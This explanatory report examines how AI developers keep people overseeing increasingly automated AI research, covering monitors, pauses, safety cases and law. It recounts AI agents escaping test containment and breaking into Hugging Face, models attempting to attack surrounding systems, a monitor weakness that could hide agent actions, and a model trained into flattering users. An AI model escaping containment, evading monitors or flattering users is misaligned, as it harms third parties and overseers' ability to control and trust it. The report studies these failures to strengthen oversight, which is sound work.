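Most of the supervision is automatic as well. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of the agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and escalates about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Staff therefore see about one flagged record in 2,000. This is a good use of their time if the automated ranking is reliable, but to check that, they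 would have to read a random sample of the rest as well as the 50 cases it selects.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, as they did when they paused some training that summer. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked.

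In OpenAI's data, agents often needed human help. Over six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people make the plans, because a one-sentence plan can take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

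Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for help less often. Fewer attend the sessions that some teams hold to troubleshoot experiments, and one team has ended its sessions. The agents are good at this troubleshooting, so the researchers may lose nothing technically. But colleagues may also have heard about each other's strange results at these sessions, and none of these indices would measure that loss.

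### A test of research decisions

Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model only the work up to that moment, and asked the model what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the first model's next step was better than the researcher's.

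In 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model available in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so it also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

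Neither set represents a researcher's ordinary day, so the two results have to be combined. If researchers go astray in a share w of their decisions, and the other decisions are like those in the second set, a model would have the better suggestion this often:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If researchers go astray in one decision in ten, the model has the better idea about 24% of the time. That share would reach 50% only if they went astray in about 68% of their decisions. The calculation is rough because many real decisions fall between the two sets and Anthropic gives the 20% figure for its models in general. Even so, it shows that the 64% figure does not mean Claude makes better research decisions than people overall.

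Anthropic ran the second test to check the judge for bias. A judge biased towards Claude's style would have favoured its suggestions in both sets, so the low figure in the second is reassuring. Hindsight is harder to rule out, because in the first set the judge had information that the researcher's idea had failed, while nobody had tried the model's idea. Even with that advantage, the model failed to win 36% of the time.

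The results make a better case for using the model as a second opinion than for replacing the researcher with it. A researcher could adopt the model's suggestion when it was better than her own choice and ignore it otherwise, but only if she could tell which was better, and nobody knows that when the decision is made. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at picking important problems, judging whether a result is reliable, and knowing when to abandon an approach.

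It adds that progress may not depend much on this advantage. Most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend their time choosing a direction, which is a small part of the work, each person directs far more work than before. By the same reasoning, each of their mistakes would affect more work.

### Research graded by people who had done it

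An outside test gives a less favourable picture of AI research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra computing for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

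They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which did well in Anthropic's August study of automated alignment researchers. In that study, the agents could tell from a numerical score whether a method had worked, but there was no such score for these questions.

The two agents did the engineering themselves, needing human help only with a fault in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

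AI reviewers also gave the agents plenty of criticism, including many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a different approach. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

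The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but both companies have since released stronger models. They also don't know how much of the laboratories' work is open-ended like this and how much consists of improving a known score. If nearly all of it consists of improving a known score, agents could fail this test and still do most of the research.

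### Paid human feedback

Contractors outside the laboratories do much of the remaining human work, supplying examples and ratings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its account how many people it pays for this, but the trade was already large by 2025. In July of that year, Reuters reported that Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and that its competitor Scale AI had $870 million.

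Developers have begun to want more specialised human work. In September 2025, according to Business Insider, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In an October 2026 essay, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" for process traces, records of the steps a professional takes to complete a task. Their examples are Meta, which they say is studying its own employees, and the data company Mercor.

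For the coding assistant, this means a programmer who once ranked two repairs might now record how she traced a fault, or build a faulty program and the tests used to score the repairs. Her work, including any mistake in her tests, then affects every attempt the assistant makes at that task, whereas a ranking covers only two answers. She still has no say over how the developer uses her work, so she has more influence on training but no more oversight of it.

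Some of this human feedback may come from AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's crowdwork site to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. These were low-paid writing tasks, so the rate may be quite different for specialists working for a laboratory today.

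*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a newer survey, covers code reviewers, whose role is closer to checking than to supplying data. In it, 79% of developers reported using AI to understand changes or guide their review. This can help reviewers do their job better, but it also makes their judgement less independent of the systems they are checking.

Raters' independence matters when a developer uses them to test an AI judge. Suppose 40% of raters copy the judge's verdict and the others agree with it 70% of the time. The developer will measure 82% agreement and overestimate the judge's reliability. Adding more raters of the same kind would not correct the figure.

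### Removing people as the bottleneck

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks researchers should step aside wherever they can measure results objectively. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months tuning the training of a GPT-2 model by hand. He then let an agent work on it alone overnight, and it found adjustments he had missed, some of which affected one another. He says "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", because an agent that waits for a person's next instruction wastes most of its time. He also thinks researchers at the big laboratories trust their own intuition too much.

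Karpathy qualifies his own advice, saying that he does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure and that anything "softer" comes out worse. The failed papers fit this view, as do the successes of agents that had a score to improve. A developer could reasonably let an agent spend the night making the coding assistant's training run faster. But it is harder to measure whether programmers can understand the assistant's repairs, and somebody would have to check any score for this because it would be a proxy.

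Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites, partly explains the pressure to go further than Karpathy suggests. It holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose human review takes 10% of a project's time, and AI makes everything else eight times as fast. The project then takes about 21% of its original time, and review accounts for nearly half of that. Review has become the most obvious place to save time, even though the reviewers work as fast as before.

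Removing an agent's wait for a human does little harm if the human is only typing the next instruction, but if the human is finding out whether the agent's work is sound, it also removes that check. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's report, says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organisations have to find tools for verifying that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions.

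Unger and Narayanan dispute the assumption that AI research should aim mainly at replacing people. They accept that automation is sometimes better, but argue that the field focuses on it too much compared with systems that work alongside people. In most current systems, a person sets a task, leaves, and comes back to verify the result.

Unger and Narayanan propose agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, respond quickly enough for a real conversation, and let a person steer them throughout the work. To explain why visible steps matter, they imagine coding agents that produce only machine code, which programmers cannot practically read. Programmers could use the resulting program but would find it very hard to improve. Unger and Narayanan argue that agents in law, medicine and science are in a similar position today, because developers have few records of how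 people in those fields work.

Unger and Narayanan's programme would address one weakness of human review, since an engineer who follows a repair as it takes shape knows more about it than one who sees only the result. But it would also take more of her time, and she might trust an agent too much because it displays its reasoning. They call their proposals tentative and experimental, and there is not yet any evidence that such agents would produce better research than Karpathy's overnight approach.

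OpenAI's figures give them some support, because people had to steer most of the longer tasks that succeeded. Anthropic's data seem to support Karpathy. Its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, and by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model rates these sessions, and it counts one as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. If engineers stopped checking the work, they would also stop correcting it, which could raise the success rate even if the work had not improved.

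## Cases where human warnings were overruled or came late, and the rules adopted since

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had doubts about, and had to withdraw it within days. In 2026, one of its teams saw an agent taking unauthorised actions, but the company did not understand what was happening until about seven weeks later. These cases show how a company responds to a warning, whereas experiments can measure how well people judge an AI system. Developers have since made it easier for staff to stop a run or a release, though outsiders can enforce few of the new rules.

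### An update that testers had doubts about

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made such updates. Developers tried many small changes to the post-training separately, combined them, and reviewed the resulting model before release. During reinforcement learning, the reward came from several signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users.

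The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Other changes involved the model's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and RL teaches the model to flatter. Only the weights have changed, so a developer who checked the accuracy of each signal separately would find no difference.

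OpenAI's automatic tests of the finished model generally gave good results, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

Nobody in these sessions explicitly named sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

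The update had good test results, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

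By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the release was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed.

Human judgement was bypassed in two ways in this episode. Managers overruled the testers, and the model learned in training to exploit users' approval, much as models in laboratory studies had learned to exploit paid raters.

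Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination as grounds for blocking a release. Previously it had used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. Testers' doubts now have a formal place in the decision, but the company did not say how strong they must be to block a release, so its managers still have to judge that.

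### When a vague warning deserves trust

It is easier to side with the testers now that the update's outcome is known. To justify trusting them in advance, OpenAI would ideally have had a record of how often their doubts had been right. Its account gives no such record, and the company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, too few to establish one.

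Even fairly unreliable testers can be worth listening to. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 7 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 28% of their objections are then correct. But suppose also that releasing a faulty update does ten times as much harm as a delay for further testing, and that further testing would find the fault. Releasing an update despite an objection then does, on average, 2.8 times as much harm as delaying it. If the testers don't object, the chance of a serious fault is only 4%, so the company should release the update.

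OpenAI also had reasons to discount the favourable results. No release test covered sycophancy, so it could have caused the testers' unease despite the good scores. The user trial was not an independent check, because training had just rewarded the model for earning users' approval. Users would probably have approved of it whether it had become more useful or only more flattering.

The company could have checked the testers' feeling by asking them for the conversations that felt wrong, giving the same requests to the old and new versions, and having other people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A few hundred requests in which a user proposes a bad plan might have been enough. If the two versions had looked equally sound, managers would have had a good reason to overrule the testers.

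The argument against giving testers much power is that any change in a familiar product will feel off to somebody, so a company that waits for everyone to be comfortable will release very little. That is a reason to let a tester's doubt trigger a further test without giving each tester a veto. The test would still be far less disruptive than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

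### Signs that took weeks to reach someone who could act

In 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions several times during training and testing. In the most serious case, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records what people noticed and did, and when.

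| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and it restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
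| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

Nobody seems to have overruled the team that saw the first signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the messages meant, so the company repaired the service and continued testing. They could have stopped the tests but didn't know of a reason to, and the people who had some of the relevant information were not making the decision. Once the tests restarted, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems in about three days, so a concern passed along through weekly meetings would have arrived too late.

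OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay of the recorded activity, in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

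In a new incident in September, a model in training gained access to the internet. According to Business Today, a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. This time software noticed the problem, but the person reviewing it had authority to act.

OpenAI staff also caught one problem early by using a model themselves. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model built for long tasks, and they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The GPT-4o testers had offered the same kind of evidence, from their own use of the model, a year earlier.

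### Pauses, and a release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case what could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to new environments first. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

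OpenAI says the pause did not halt all research. After the pause ended, the largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026).

During the same weeks, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that based on test results and expert assessments it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It tightened its monitoring of Astra on that basis, before concluding on 1 September that the model had such capabilities. OpenAI had resolved doubts about GPT-4o in favour of release, but this time it chose precautions.

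The September incident led to a second pause. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and accepted that it might pause again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, which relayed NBC News. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

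Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. It also quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

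In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

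In this case, human judgement prevailed over a planned release date and any revenue the model would have earned. It did not have to outweigh good test results, as the GPT-4o testers' judgement would have had to. After the July incident, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of trials, while the first Astra model never did. Managers deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra could point to test results, so nobody had to argue from intuition alone. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch when tests go badly, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the tests went well and experienced staff were still uneasy.

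Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the company's security, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

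The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. It now waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people time to find faults in a model before its work affects the next one, and they will need that time if models keep taking over more of the research.

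### Rules that companies have set for themselves

Since the summer, OpenAI has had a rule for what to do when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't. The pause can therefore come about an hour after detection, which would have been fast enough in July. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

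The rule protects people's power to stop a run without requiring a tired or uncertain engineer to win an argument first. Its main weakness is false alarms. If 99 alerts in 100 turn out to be nothing, staff may start to dismiss them quickly, and the 30 minutes will become a formality. OpenAI is also working towards monitors that shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone. People would set the conditions for these shutdowns and review them afterwards.

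On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend both manual and automated review of training data, tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and an alert system that can automatically pause a run and call a person. They also recommend that automatic graders not see a model's written reasoning, because training might then teach the model to hide bad intentions from its monitors.

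The guidelines also point towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea while a model is still in training. For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that the next RL run cannot do serious damage outside the company. Supporting claims could be that the assistant can't leave its test environment, that monitors would notice if it did, and that somebody could stop it in time. Each would need evidence, such as the results of attempted escapes, planted violations and timed drills.

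A reviewer can reject a specific claim in a safety case, which is easier than objecting to a whole training run. But the safety case's value depends on the judgement of the people who check it, and no benchmark exists for judging safety arguments. In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it had introduced them, and it now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. No outside body can stop a run because its safety case is weak.

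Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and priorities the company wants the model to have, addresses the worry that an AI will itself disregard human judgement. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. It may disagree openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is still imperfect, so a version of Claude could have mistaken beliefs or harmful values without realising it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

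Anthropic wants Claude to accept human oversight even when it is confident of its own judgement, so that the commitment does not fade as the model learns more. This goes further than the mathematical models of deference, such as the off-switch game, in which the machine lets a person decide only while it is unsure what she wants. But the commitment is meant to guard against mistakes in training, and Anthropic has to instil it through that same imperfect training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude can protect people's ability to stop and correct a model only if the training works, so a developer still needs tests and containment.

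Outside evaluators could check whether a company follows its own rules. In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment. There was no agreement on basic standards for such evaluations by 23 September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

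Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a trial of outside evaluation that spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This kind of access helps outsiders check results, but a company can still withdraw it, and an evaluator who finds a dangerous run can report it but has no power to stop it.

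The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, who agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help people inside and outside a company check its work.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a system that follows human intentions could be hard to control if people could not understand it. Before crossing the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its models. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, since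 a company that stops alone may lose ground to rivals.

The proposal would combine perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A model that typically gives the right next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

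### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop the system. Providers must build these features during development, but Article 14 does not require anyone to watch a training run. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The EU has postponed these duties, and the first will not apply until December 2027.

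The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models apply more directly to training. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development, and report serious incidents. They must also document how they trained the model. The European Commission can fine companies that fail to comply, but these duties do not give any employee the right to halt a training run.

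Companies also have to decide which models the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company plans to meet its European and Californian duties, covers models it has released. For models in internal use, it applies only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so whether the framework covers incidents of that kind depends on how the company interprets this exception.

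California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It also comes closest of the new rules to protecting people who raise an alarm, because it covers employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The protection would probably not have covered the GPT-4o testers, because the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that these laws require published frameworks and reports on individual models. Anthropic proposes adding regular reports on a developer's overall risks and regular evaluation by independent experts.

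| Rule or pledge | Human role it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release rules since GPT-4o | Checking results; stopping a release | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Stopping a run | OpenAI |
| Safety cases for training | Checking results; stopping a run | OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution on oversight | Stopping and correcting a model | Anthropic, as far as its training works |
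| Embedded outside evaluators | Checking results | Nobody outside the companies so far |
| White House accord | Checking results | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Checking outputs and stopping a system in use | Public authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Checking results | The European Commission |
| California and New York laws | Checking results; in California, also warning of danger | State authorities |

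None of these rules requires a developer to keep people supplying examples or rating outputs, so a company could automate both completely and still comply. Amodei's proposed law would let authorities block releases or deployments that pose unacceptable risks, which is the strongest power missing from the table. Critics of his proposals say tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies too much influence over the standards.

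### What case reports leave out

Case reports cannot show how often human warnings are right. Companies publish them when they have ignored a warning and something has gone wrong. They have much less reason to write about a mistaken warning or an uneventful training run. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 would look more reasonable if testers had objected to 20 earlier updates that all proved harmless, and much worse if they had objected only twice before and been right both times.

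The companies also write most of the accounts, and they have an interest in how the events are presented. OpenAI uses its September pause to argue for common standards. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that announcing a pause costs a company money or proves that it takes a risk seriously.

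It is unclear when the September pause began. If it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, it began on 20 September, a Sunday. But The Insider reported that OpenAI decided on it a few hours after disclosing a set of incidents from the summer, and that disclosure came on a Friday. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and more later. The timing matters for judging whether the company acted because of what its monitors had found or because of public attention.

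Developers could make later cases easier to judge by recording every objection before a release or a major training run, along with the decision and its reasons, and publishing the full record after a fixed period. The record would include cases where nothing went wrong, so nobody could choose which warnings to remember once the outcome was known.
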